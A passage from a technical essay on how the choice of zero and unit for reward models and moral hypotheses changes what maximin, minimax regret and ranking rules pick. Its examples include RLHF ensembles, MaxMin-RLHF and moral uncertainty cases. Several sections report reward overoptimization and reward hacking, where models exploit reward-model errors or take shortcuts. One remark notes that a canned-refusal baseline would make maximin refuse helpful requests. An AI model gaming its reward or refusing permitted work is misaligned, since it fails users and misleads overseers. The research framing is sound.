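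Scoring responses also differs from scoring policies. Lu and Jiang combine the rewards for each response and then average over responses, whereas maximin and minimax regret, as applied to policies so far, average first and then find the worst objective. Suppose one policy's responses score (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, while another policy's responses always score (0.4, 0.4). If we measure shortfalls from 1, every response from the first policy has a largest shortfall of 1, compared with 0.6 for the second, so training on individual responses favours the second. But the first policy averages 0.5 on both objectives, so a worst-case rule for policies would choose it. A designer therefore has to decide whether each response must be acceptable under every hypothesis, or only the policy's average.

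## Putting learned reward models on a common scale

Developers of language models rarely write reward functions by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to produce bad replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so researchers have tried training several reward models and judging each reply by its lowest score. This is maximin with the reward models as the value hypotheses. Putting these models on a common scale is especially difficult because each model's zero can change from prompt to prompt.

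### What pairwise comparisons determine

The usual training method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains in terms of hidden strengths. Each reply has a strength e^r, where r is its reward, and people choose a reply with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. For prompt x, the probability that someone prefers reply y_1 to reply y_2 is therefore

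σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the reply the person preferred.

This formula uses only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt. Adding a number C(x) to the score of every reply to prompt x changes no prediction, so the data can't determine C(x). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that if each reward model has its own C(x), the minimum and the median across models are meaningless. Reward models trained on labels for single replies, such as whether a summary is accurate, don't have this problem.

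The comparisons do fix a unit. A gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring reply at odds of about 2.7 to 1, so doubling every gap would change the predicted odds. But this unit, the log-odds, measures how consistently people choose one reply over another, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers a reply with one fewer spelling mistake, the gap will be large even though the improvement is trivial. A group whose members choose erratically will get a reward model with small gaps, even if the choice matters a lot to them.

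Suppose two reward models score two replies to one prompt. Model 1 gives reply P a score of 2 and reply Q a score of 0, which implies an 88% chance that a person prefers P. Model 2 gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 2, which implies a 73% chance that a person prefers Q. The worst scores are 1 for P and 0 for Q, so maximin picks P. Subtracting 3 from all of model 2's scores for this prompt would not change its predictions, but the worst scores would become −2 for P and −1 for Q, and maximin would pick Q.

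Like other shifts, the offset doesn't change the choice under averaging, or under minimax regret if the agent measures regret separately for each prompt. It can still change the choice if we penalize disagreement between the models. If we subtract half the variance from each average, P scores higher before the shift (1.375 against 0.5) and Q scores higher after it (−0.625 against −2).

### Ways to fix the zero and the unit

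The table applies four remedies to this example. The first number in each pair comes from model 1.

| Remedy | Zero | Unit | P | Q | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre each model on the pair | Average of P and Q | Log-odds | 1; −0.5 | −1; 0.5 | P |
| Convert to z-scores over the pair | Average of P and Q | Standard deviation | 1; −1 | −1; 1 | Tie |
| Subtract the score of P | P | Log-odds | 0; 0 | −2; 1 | P |
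| Subtract the score of Q | Q | Log-odds | 2; −1 | 0; 0 | Q |

All four remove the offset, but they don't agree on the choice.

Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))². The penalty pushes the sum of the two scores towards zero, so zero lies midway between the scores of the replies that people compared. It does not depend on the gap between the scores, so it leaves the unit unchanged. However, models trained on different pairs of replies will have different zeros, and nothing fixes the offset on prompts unlike the training data.

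Z-scores set both the zero and the unit. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, computes them over several sampled replies to the same prompt, which cancels C(x) exactly. Those replies are a narrow reference set with the drawbacks described earlier, including the tie whenever there are only two replies and two models disagree about which is better. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) similarly finds that when training normalizes rewards within pairs of replies, all that matters is which reply has the higher reward.

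The scale also moves as the language model learns, because the sampled replies change. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines yes-or-no criteria with continuous scores from a reward model, describes drastic fluctuations in running means and variances early in training. To avoid them, it computes one mean and one standard deviation for each reward from the starting model's replies, then freezes them. This keeps the scale fixed, but a single mean can't remove offsets that differ between prompts. After enough training, the frozen statistics may also describe replies that the model no longer produces.

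Subtracting the score of a reference reply cancels the offset C(x), even on unfamiliar prompts, because both scores include it. A score of zero then means a 50% chance of being preferred to the reference. But the reward model has to score the reference correctly, since an error there shifts the score of every other reply.

As with other baselines, maximin picks the reference reply if it is available and Pareto-optimal. This happens in the last two rows of the table. If a designer used "I can't answer that" as the reference for both helpfulness and harmlessness, maximin would refuse whenever refusing was the most harmless option, however helpful the alternatives were.

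### Log-sigmoid transformation around a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a reference reply differently. They define a reply as good if a person would prefer it to the reference, and train the language model on the logarithm of the probability that its reply is good:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

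Well below the reference, u rises almost in step with r. Above it, u flattens out, so improving an already good reply adds little to u. Raising a reply's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% can make that reply 10 times as likely after training on raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely after training on transformed ones.

When there are several properties, they add the transformed scores. If judgments of the properties are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the reply is good on every property. For example, one reply might have a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the first reply has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second only 45%.

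After the agent subtracts the reference scores, it applies the same increasing function, the log-sigmoid, to every score. This can change the choice under minimax regret but not under maximin. With Q as the reference in the earlier example, the largest regrets become 0.62 for P and 0.57 for Q, so the minimax regret choice switches from P to Q. The total score is also higher for P before the transformation and higher for Q after it.

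Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained for one property at a time, the reference for harmlessness was a canned refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 replies to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the replies' rewards. When they trained for both properties together, they set both references at the starting model's median or 75th percentile reward. These choices work like weights, because lowering the reference for one property makes its score level off sooner, and training then concentrates on the other.

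The transformed sum produced replies that beat the starting model's median on both properties more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. This held for both reinforcement learning and best-of-k sampling, which generates k replies and returns the one with the highest score. Transformation also reduced shortcuts such as telling users to see a therapist or a doctor.

Their ablation tests the two steps separately, for helpfulness only. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected with a single reward, since it shifts all replies to a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using raw rewards. Each prompt has its own offset, so a fixed 0 means something different for each one, and some replies can reach the flat part of the curve too early while others never get near it. This is good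 evidence that a nonlinear method needs a meaningful zero for each prompt, but the experiments combine scores by adding them, not by taking the minimum.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. Their worst-case rule takes the lowest of the five scores and has no term for centring or rescaling. The models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial values of their final layer and the order of the data. That may have kept their offsets similar, although the training objective doesn't require it.

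The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. They looked for overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They found none when they chose the best of up to 12,500 replies by the lowest score that any learned reward model gave each reply. Choosing by the average score led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score prevented overoptimization if they added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

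Much of this benefit comes from having five models rather than from taking the minimum. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, the average beat single reward models in 57.8% of comparisons, and the minimum did so in 58.3%, with standard deviations of about one percentage point.

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum less favourably. They used human comparisons, applied their centring penalty, and built some ensembles from separately pretrained models, which made the members more diverse. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the starting model.

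| Size of reward models | Single model | Minimum of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The models share a convention for zero, so the last two columns differ only in how the scores are combined. The minimum beats a single model, but it beats the average only at the smallest size. Neither study compares the minimum of centred scores with the minimum of uncentred ones, a comparison that would show how much the common zero matters.

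No choice of scale can help if all the reward models make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, because the reward models in the ensemble all rewarded lists.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) made ensembles cheaper by giving one shared network several output layers, and also combined their scores with a minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived the common ways of combining scores from one formula:

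−β log(average over i of e^(−r_i/β)).

Like smooth Chebyshev scalarization, this way of combining the ensemble's scores moves from the worst case towards the average as its parameter β grows. At intermediate values of β, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores follow a normal distribution. The minimum is said to suit a designer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. It can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are alike, because it discards all but the lowest score.

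The formula assumes that the scores are already comparable. Adding a constant to one model's scores leaves the comparison between replies unchanged only in the limit where the formula becomes an average. For any finite β, lowering one model's scores gives that model more influence, as it does under maximin.

### Maximin over groups of people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the minimum expected reward over groups of people with different preferences. If the developers don't know who belongs to which group, the method first assigns each user to the reward model that makes that user's choices most probable, retrains each model on its users, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model in steps, each time improving the expected reward of the group that currently has the lowest.

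None of these steps puts the groups' rewards on a common scale. The method averages over prompts before comparing groups, so only each model's average offset matters, but that offset can still differ between groups. If one model's scores were 5 lower throughout, its group could look worst off at every step, and the language model would learn only from that group. By the earlier result about shifts, suitable offsets could make any Pareto-optimal policy the maximin choice. *MPO* (2025) connects the objective to a weighted sum of rewards in which an adversary chooses the weights. An adversary would put all the weight on the group with the lowered scores.

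In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated users with opposing preferences, and the researchers measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original. On one dataset, answers from the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. With a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from both groups, the win rates were 56% and 52%. When the first group had ten times as many users, the rates fell to 55.1% and 45.1%.

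These results show that the full method serves a minority better than one pooled reward model does, but not whether taking the minimum causes the improvement, because the comparison doesn't include training two reward models and averaging them. The groups' scales may also have been similar by chance, since both groups had the same number of users, all simulated by the same model.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) discusses Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimizes the largest preference-training loss of any group. A group's reward offset doesn't affect a Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences in reward. But a group whose members choose erratically will have a high loss under any model, so the method may concentrate on a group it can't help.

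### Testing the scale and the minimum separately

The most informative comparison is in *RVPO*, by Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026). They trained language models to answer medical questions, and another language model judged whether each reply met each of the question's 5 to 17 criteria. These yes-or-no rewards don't have Bradley–Terry offsets, but they can differ greatly in variance.

The table shows scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, averaged over five training runs. The first number in each pair is from the best checkpoint and the second is from the end of training.

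| How the rewards are combined | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw rewards | 0.179; 0.064 | 0.213; 0.035 | 0.232; 0.039 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.178; 0.111 | 0.192; 0.022 | 0.207; 0.042 |
| Minimum of z-scores | 0.180; 0.136 | 0.190; 0.041 | 0.243; 0.157 |
| Soft minimum of z-scores | 0.180; 0.154 | 0.214; 0.152 | 0.254; 0.217 |

The last three rows use the same scale, so comparing them shows the effect of the minimum. At the best checkpoint, the plain minimum helped only the largest model. The soft minimum, which has the same form as Hahami and colleagues' formula, did better than the average for the two larger models. It also reduced the decline late in training at every model size.

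The soft minimum has a setting that controls how close it is to the plain minimum. Montero and colleagues chose this setting using the same benchmark at the middle size. The results are sensitive to the setting. In single runs, raising it from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.

The first two rows test scaling, and z-scores didn't improve the best checkpoint at any size. But the test is flawed because the raw sum gives essential criteria more weight than optional ones, and z-scores erase these weights along with any other multiplier. In a single run at the middle size, applying the weights after computing z-scores raised the final score of the average from 0.026 to 0.213. A designer who uses z-scores should therefore apply any intended weights afterwards.

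Scaling had a clearer benefit when Montero and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With raw rewards, the larger correctness reward dominated the formatting reward, and formatting didn't improve until step 25. Z-scores made formatting improve earlier and raised the smaller model's benchmark accuracy from 70.4% to 71.9%. With the soft minimum, models learned formatting even faster, but accuracy stayed at 71.9%. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that when rewards differ in scale, variance or difficulty, a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards the easier ones, even if every reward is valid.

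These experiments provide some evidence that taking a minimum helps when rewards are on a fixed scale, and that scaling helps when rewards are summed. But none of them takes a minimum of unscaled rewards, so they don't measure how much scaling helps a minimum.

Z-scoring can also make a minimum depend on noise, because it gives a mostly random reward the same variance as an informative one, so the random reward is often the lowest. Montero and colleagues flipped half of the judgments on one criterion at random. The plain minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times for the soft minimum. They detected no harm to the benchmark score, but they tested only their smallest model.

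### Regret-based objectives

Offsets don't affect regret, so one could use regret in place of reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) do this for preferences over reasoning steps in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. When a model reasons in several steps, the undetermined offset can differ at every step, much as in potential shaping. They interpret a person's preference as a judgment of how far each step falls short of the best available continuation, and this shortfall doesn't depend on the offset. They report consistent gains in mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. Their method compares a reply with optimal behaviour under only one set of preferences, so it doesn't test minimax regret across several.

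*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* comes closer because it compares each group's welfare with what that group could get from its own best feasible lottery, but the groups' welfare must still be measured in a common unit.

Regret also depends on which options are feasible. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a bound on regret for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another, so it aims to learn each stakeholder's weights on the relevant considerations instead. It also shows how regret can measure how close the estimated weights are to the true ones. Suppose the true weights u and the estimated weights û are vectors of length 1, and the options are all vectors of length 1. The best option for u is u itself, with a value of u·u = 1, so acting on û has a regret of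 1 − u·û. This is half the squared distance between u and û, so a regret of at most ε²/2 guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true weights.

Choosing an option whose largest regret is small also limits how much the choice of zero can matter. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies language models that take a user's weights on several objectives as an input. It proves that if a model is within ε of the best achievable value for every set of weights, its worst-case value is within ε of the best possible worst case. The same reasoning applies to a fixed list of hypotheses, wherever their zeros are. In the five-option example, B's largest regret is 4, so whatever constants we add to U and V, B's worst score is at most 4 below that of the option maximin picks.

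## Using only rankings when comparison is rejected

An agent may reject every comparison between its hypotheses, perhaps because of the sceptical arguments described earlier. It can still use each hypothesis's ranking of the options. Strictly increasing rescalings leave these rankings unchanged, so the agent doesn't have to choose a zero or a unit for the original scores. However, most rules that use only rankings need credences, and most lack the caution that makes maximin attractive.

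The table scores each option in the five-option example by how many others it beats.

| Option | Beats under U | Beats under V | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

### Following the most credible hypothesis

Under My Favourite Theory, an agent chooses an option that their most credible theory permits. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014, *In defence of my favourite theory*) argue that this rule prescribes consistent choices over time without comparing theories. In their version, less credible theories matter only when the favourite permits several options. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by making the most credible theory a dictator.

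My Favourite Option tells the agent to choose the option most likely to be permissible. To apply it, the agent needs to know the best options under every hypothesis, not just the most credible one. When there are only two options, it picks the one favoured by the hypotheses with more total credence, so its choices can form the same cycle as those of the narrow methods earlier.

Neither rule is cautious. Under both, an agent with 60% credence in U chooses A, the worst option according to V. The agent would never choose B, C or D, since none of these is best under either hypothesis. MacAskill and colleagues object to this using the case of Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is slightly wrong on both views, and each of the other two is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The slightly wrong option seems the sensible hedge,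 but Susan can't choose it under either rule because she is certain that it is wrong.

### Counting pairwise victories

Voting methods can use more of each ranking. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a judge believes that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. The other two theories both rank conviction last. She has 34% credence in the one that ranks a retrial first and 31% in the one that ranks acquittal first. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both recommend conviction, although every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

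A Condorcet method compares the options in pairs and selects any option that wins all its contests. Here a retrial beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. Sometimes every option loses a contest, so the method needs a further rule. The Simpson–Kramer method selects the option whose largest defeat is smallest. This is a kind of minimax, but it doesn't limit how bad the choice could be, only how much credence opposes it.

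MacAskill and colleagues reject all Condorcet methods because gaining credence in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. In their example, a military commander who divides her credence among five moral theories is choosing how to get aid through enemy territory. Under the Simpson–Kramer method, she should at first arm her soldiers heavily. After new arguments raise her credence in the fifth theory from 1/16 to 1/4, she should bomb an ammunition factory instead, even though the fifth theory ranks that option below arming the soldiers.

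One recommendation is to use the Borda rule. Under each theory's ranking, an option gets one point for each option it beats and loses one for each that beats it. The agent multiplies each theory's scores by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. Raising the credence of a theory then never makes the result worse by that theory's standards. Other scoring systems share this property, but only Borda also satisfies Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one.

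In the five-option example with equal credences, all the options tie, because every step down the table loses one place under U and gains one under V. Unequal credences break the tie in favour of an extreme option. With 60% credence in U, the average number of options beaten is 2.4 for A, 2.2 for B and 2 for C, so the Borda rule picks A. The rule can favour compromises, as it does for the judge, but it doesn't protect against the worst hypothesis.

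### Choosing the best worst rank

The ranking rule closest to maximin picks the option whose worst rank under any hypothesis is best. In the example it picks C, as the rank-based bargaining solution did. It also picks a retrial in the judge's case and the slightly wrong option in Susan's.

| Rule | What it uses | Credences | Choice with 60% in U | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Best options under one hypothesis | Yes | A | Convict |
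| My Favourite Option | Best options under each hypothesis | Yes | A | Convict |
| Condorcet methods | Preferences between pairs | Yes | A | Retrial |
| Borda rule | Full rankings | Yes | A | Retrial |
| Best worst rank | Full rankings | No | C | Retrial |

MacAskill and colleagues consider the intuition behind this rule when they defend Cancellation. If two equally credible theories rank three options in opposite orders, the middle option might seem best. They call this the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion and reject it because they favour risk neutrality when expected values are available. An agent that has already chosen maximin doesn't accept risk neutrality, so their argument gives it no reason to prefer Borda.

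A more serious problem is that the worst-rank rule still compares levels. It treats third place under U as exactly as good as third place under V, although neither hypothesis implies this. In effect, the agent has replaced each option's utility with the number of options it beats and then applied maximin. The Borda rule requires a similar assumption about units, since it counts one place under U as worth one place under V. Someone who thinks that comparisons between hypotheses are meaningless can accept these assumptions as conventions, but could accept range normalization as a convention too.

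### What rankings leave out

Rankings don't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose V scored A, B and C at −1,002, −1,001 and −1,000, and still scored D and E at 9 and 10. The order would be the same, so the worst-rank rule would still pick C. Maximin on these scores would pick D, which is only 4 points worse than C under U but 1,009 points better under V.

A defender of rankings can reply that this objection assumes the comparison between U and V that the agent rejects. This answers only part of the objection, because the agent can know from V alone that the gap between C and D is 1,009 times the gap between D and E. Range normalization uses this information and picks D.

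MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. They suggest that Kant's ethics may be one, because it ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone, but doesn't seem to determine which gap is larger. When a theory's gaps are meaningful, they think the Borda rule discards too much information. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The second option is only a tenth of the range below the best on each theory. But with equal credence in the two theories, the Borda rule ties all three options.

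One benefit of ignoring the size of gaps is that a disastrous option affects the choice no more than any other last-placed option would. Adding F, which scores −90 under V, changed the choice on the range scale from B to A, but the worst-rank rule still picks C.

### Counting options and counting theories

Duplicate options are a problem for rankings as well as for means and variances. If we add two more copies of A, B beats three options under both U and V, while C still beats only two under U. The worst-rank choice then moves from C to B, even though the copies give the agent nothing new to choose.

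Borda's recommendation can change in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent who can divert a runaway train, push a man in front of it or do nothing. Given the agent's credences, Borda recommends diverting the train. If she learns that she can push the switch either left or right, with the same effect, and these are listed as two options, Borda recommends doing nothing. They again propose that the two versions share one option's weight.

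My Favourite Theory has a different counting problem. An agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival follows utilitarianism. If it then distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%, it has to follow the rival, even if the versions agree about the current decision.

Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one if the agent is certain it will never face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes the agent's credence in its favourite theory tiny in practice. Their example is an agent who is 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but divides that credence equally among 98 precise versions of the view. Each version gets 1%, so if the remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, the agent must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose it.

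Gustafsson answers that this example is persuasive either because we are relying on My Favourite Option, which leads to cycles, or because we think the 98 versions belong together. In the second case, there is a principled way to group theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

The Borda rule and My Favourite Option avoid this problem because they add up credence across theories. The worst-rank rule avoids it too, because a second copy of a hypothesis never changes an option's worst rank. But a new hypothesis can change it, however improbable the hypothesis is, and any hypothesis that ranks C last would be enough to stop the rule from choosing C.

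### Gustafsson's sequential case

Gustafsson's main objection uses the two decisions described earlier. In each, the agent has just heard an argument that raised its credence in one theory from 50% to 60%. The argument was equally likely to favour T1 or T2. The agent now chooses between a compromise worth 4 on both theories and an alternative worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other.

1. In each decision, the alternative is best according to the theory with 60% credence. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and Condorcet methods therefore choose it. So does Borda, which gives it 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the compromise −0.2.
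2. To judge this plan by T1's standards, suppose that T1 is true. The probability that the argument favours T1 is then (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.
3. On T1, the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it has the same expected value on T2.
4. Choosing the compromise both times is worth 4 on each theory.

No step in the argument requires comparing T1 with T2, so moral uncertainty does not justify following the worse plan. More generally, if the agent's credence will rise by ε, the plan is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 when ε is less than 1/4.

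Variance normalization is no safer when there are only two options, even though it uses cardinal scores. Like every narrow method, it then treats all preferences as equally strong. In the first decision, the alternative's 1-point advantage on T1 counts as much as its 3-point disadvantage on T2, so credence alone determines the choice. Gustafsson argues that the problem is general. Without comparisons, we can say only that the two theories disagree about each decision and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what the agent could do except follow that one.

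It may seem odd for a philosophical argument to determine which options the agent will face, so in a second version of the case an independent random event determines this instead. The compromise is now worth 6 on both theories, and each alternative is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. With credence again rising to 60%, an agent using the same rules follows a plan worth 5.3 on each theory, although always compromising is worth 6.

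The worst-rank rule ties the two options in each decision, so it allows the worse plan without requiring it. The rule does better if the agent ranks complete plans at the start. Of the four possible plans in the first version, always compromising ranks second on both theories and always taking the alternative ranks third on both, so the rule selects the compromise. Gustafsson objects that sticking with an initial plan ignores new moral evidence and gives one moment a special status for no clear reason. The first objection has less force against an agent whose rule never uses credences, but the second still applies.

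He concludes that maximizing expected value may still be the best approach even if the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, because any fixed rates prevent the problem. Fixed rates alone don't prevent it for maximin. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two decisions the agent faces. In both, a compromise scores 2 on each theory. The alternative scores 10 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one decision, and the reverse in the other. Maximin chooses the compromise each time, which has an expected value of 2 on both theories, whereas always choosing the alternative has an expected value of 5.5 on both. Minimax regret chooses the alternative here. A maximin agent can avoid the loss by evaluating whole plans rather than single decisions.

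### Between rankings and cardinal scores

Some methods keep the gaps within each theory where they exist and use ranks only where they don't. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same total to distribute over the options, as in elections where voters can divide a fixed number of votes among the candidates. If c(x) is a theory's original score for option x and s is the fixed total, the new score is

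s × c(x) / (sum of c over all the options).

The original scores must not be negative. If a theory only ranks options, Leicht assigns 0 to the lowest rank and makes the steps between ranks equal before scaling, so the agent can combine it with theories that score options. Suppose U only ranked the options, and each theory's scores were scaled to total 100. The options would score 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 under U, and 0, 18, 24, 27 and 30 under V. Maximin would pick C, whose worst score is 20.

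Leicht's proposal, which is for agents that maximize expected value, aims to give theories equal influence while letting stakes matter. Suppose the choice is between a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a hundred people with 101 each. Total utilitarianism would give almost all its points to the larger population. Average utilitarianism would divide its points almost evenly, 49.75 to 50.25, so it would have much less influence on this choice.

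These stakes depend on where each hypothesis puts its zero. In the five-option example, when the worst option scores 0 under both hypotheses, the method is the same as Sen's scale, and minimax regret picks B. If we first add 90 to every V score, V's points are spread almost evenly across the options, and minimax regret picks A. Expected value with equal credences also switches from B to A. Maximin picks C in both cases, because a fixed total gives every hypothesis the same average score and C is the only option above average under both.

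Like Sen's scale, the method favours theories on which one option is far better than the rest over theories on which one option is far worse and the rest are about equally good. Leicht replies that a theory with one clear favourite should have more influence when the agent will choose only one option. If some non-moral reason rules out that favourite, the theory has few points left for the other options, while a theory of the second kind still has a lot of influence.

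MacAskill and colleagues tentatively combine theories that give cardinal scores with theories that only rank options by giving Borda scores the same variance as cardinal scores. They first considered merging the comparable theories and then using Borda to combine the result with the theories that only rank. But this shares a flaw with Condorcet methods: an option can go from losing to winning when the agent loses credence in a theory that favours it. Suppose the agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks A above B above C, 2/9 in one that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that scores them 0, 10 and 20. Merging the last two gives a ranking of C, B, A with 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the agent then rejects the second theory, which favours A, and keeps the ratio of the other two credences the same, A wins.

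### Ranking rules in AI systems

Few AI systems that deal with moral uncertainty rely on rankings alone. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* comes closest to My Favourite Theory, because users can give priority to the theory they believe more. In the main example, utilitarianism recommends stealing insulin while an absolute prohibition recommends waiting, so the choice depends on which theory has priority. Giving one theory priority offers no protection if that theory is wrong.

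The budget-based voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested is closer to Leicht's proposal than to a ranking rule. Szabo and Modgil cite several other AI papers that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups, but they treat maximizing expected value as the standard approach and use it themselves.

Their firefighting robot saved the patient even though both theories favoured saving the insulin, because its credences differed between the two actions. If we replace the theories' values with ranks, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 on both theories, so the robot saves the insulin whatever its credences are. This works because there are only two options. With four, an option ranked second and last by the two theories can outscore one ranked first and third respectively, which both theories prefer, if the robot's credences vary enough between actions.

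## Testing how far the action depends on the normalization

An agent can rarely prove that its zero and unit are the right ones, but it can check whether other defensible choices would lead to a different action. The check has four steps:

1. List the admissible zeros and units, meaning those the agent has no good reason to reject.
2. Find the option that the decision rule picks on each scale.
3. Report every option picked, along with the scales that lead to it.
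4. If there is more than one, look for an option that comes close to winning on every scale.

The list of scales should be fixed before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can drop the scales that give unwelcome answers. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports how its results vary across scales and other choices of method. It ranks 135 countries 48 times, using seven normalizations, three sets of weights, two ways of combining the indicators and several methods based on ranks. It uses 47 of these rankings to derive a confidence interval for each country's position.

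### Sensitivity intervals

The minimax regret choice doesn't depend on where each utility function's zero is set. With two hypotheses, the normalization therefore affects the choice only through k, the number by which the agent multiplies V's scores. In the five-option example, the choice moves from A to E in order as k rises, changing at 0.3, 1.25, 4.5 and 10. An agent that can only narrow k to an interval can use these thresholds to see which options minimax regret might select.

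| Admissible values of k | Options that win somewhere |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | B |
| 0.5 to 2 | B, C |
| 0.2 to 5 | A, B, C, D |
| Any positive number | All five |

With the second interval, the agent only has to decide whether k is above 1.25, the value at which B's regret of 4 under V is as serious as C's regret of 5 under U. This is easier than determining k exactly.

If the agent can't answer that question, it can divide each option's worst regret by the lowest available at the same k. At k = 2, B's worst regret is 8 and C's is 5, so B's ratio is 1.6. At k = 0.5, C's worst regret is 5 and B's is 3, so C's ratio is 1.67. The ratios for A, D and E all reach at least 3 somewhere in the interval. An agent that tolerates a ratio of up to 1.75 can therefore accept either B or C throughout the interval. Ratios work better than differences here because they are the same whether we express regret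 in units of U or of V.

With more hypotheses, each has its own multiplier and perhaps its own range. To confirm that an option wins under minimax regret on every admissible scale, the agent needs to check only one scale per hypothesis, with that hypothesis's multiplier as high as possible and all the others as low as possible. Suppose x has a larger worst regret than y on some scale, and hypothesis i produces x's worst regret. If i's multiplier is raised to its maximum and the others are lowered to their minimums, x's worst regret is still larger, because x's regret under i stays above y's and y's other regrets cannot grow. So if x loses on any admissible scale, it also loses on one of these extreme scales. But checking only the extremes can miss options that win elsewhere. If k runs from 0.2 to 20, A and E win at the extremes, but B, C and D each win somewhere in between.

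For maximin, we also need to find how far the zero can move without changing the choice. With the original units, maximin still picks B if we raise V by up to 7 or lower it by up to 1. If we keep each hypothesis's worst option at 0 and vary k, maximin picks D when k is below 0.125, C when k is between 0.125 and 0.83, and B when k is higher. Shrinking V therefore moves maximin towards the options V favours, as lowering V did, but moves minimax regret in the opposite direction.

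### The choices side by side

The table lists choices from the earlier sections. F is the disaster that scores −90 under V, and S is the default that scores 4 under both hypotheses.

| Scale | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | B | B |
| Range | B | B |
| z-scores | C | B |
| Mean at 0, best at 1 | C | C |
| Status quo D at 0, original units | D | B |
| Default S at 0, original units | B | B |
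| Ranks | C | C |
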